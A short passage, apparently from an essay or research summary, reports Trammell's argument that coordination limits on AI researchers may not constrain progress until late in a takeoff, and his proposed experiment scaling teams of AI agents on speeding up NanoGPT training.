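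Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them, so past data are little help in estimating m. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. That would raise the limit a lot at first, and it might not constrain progress until late in a takeoff.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show the team size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.
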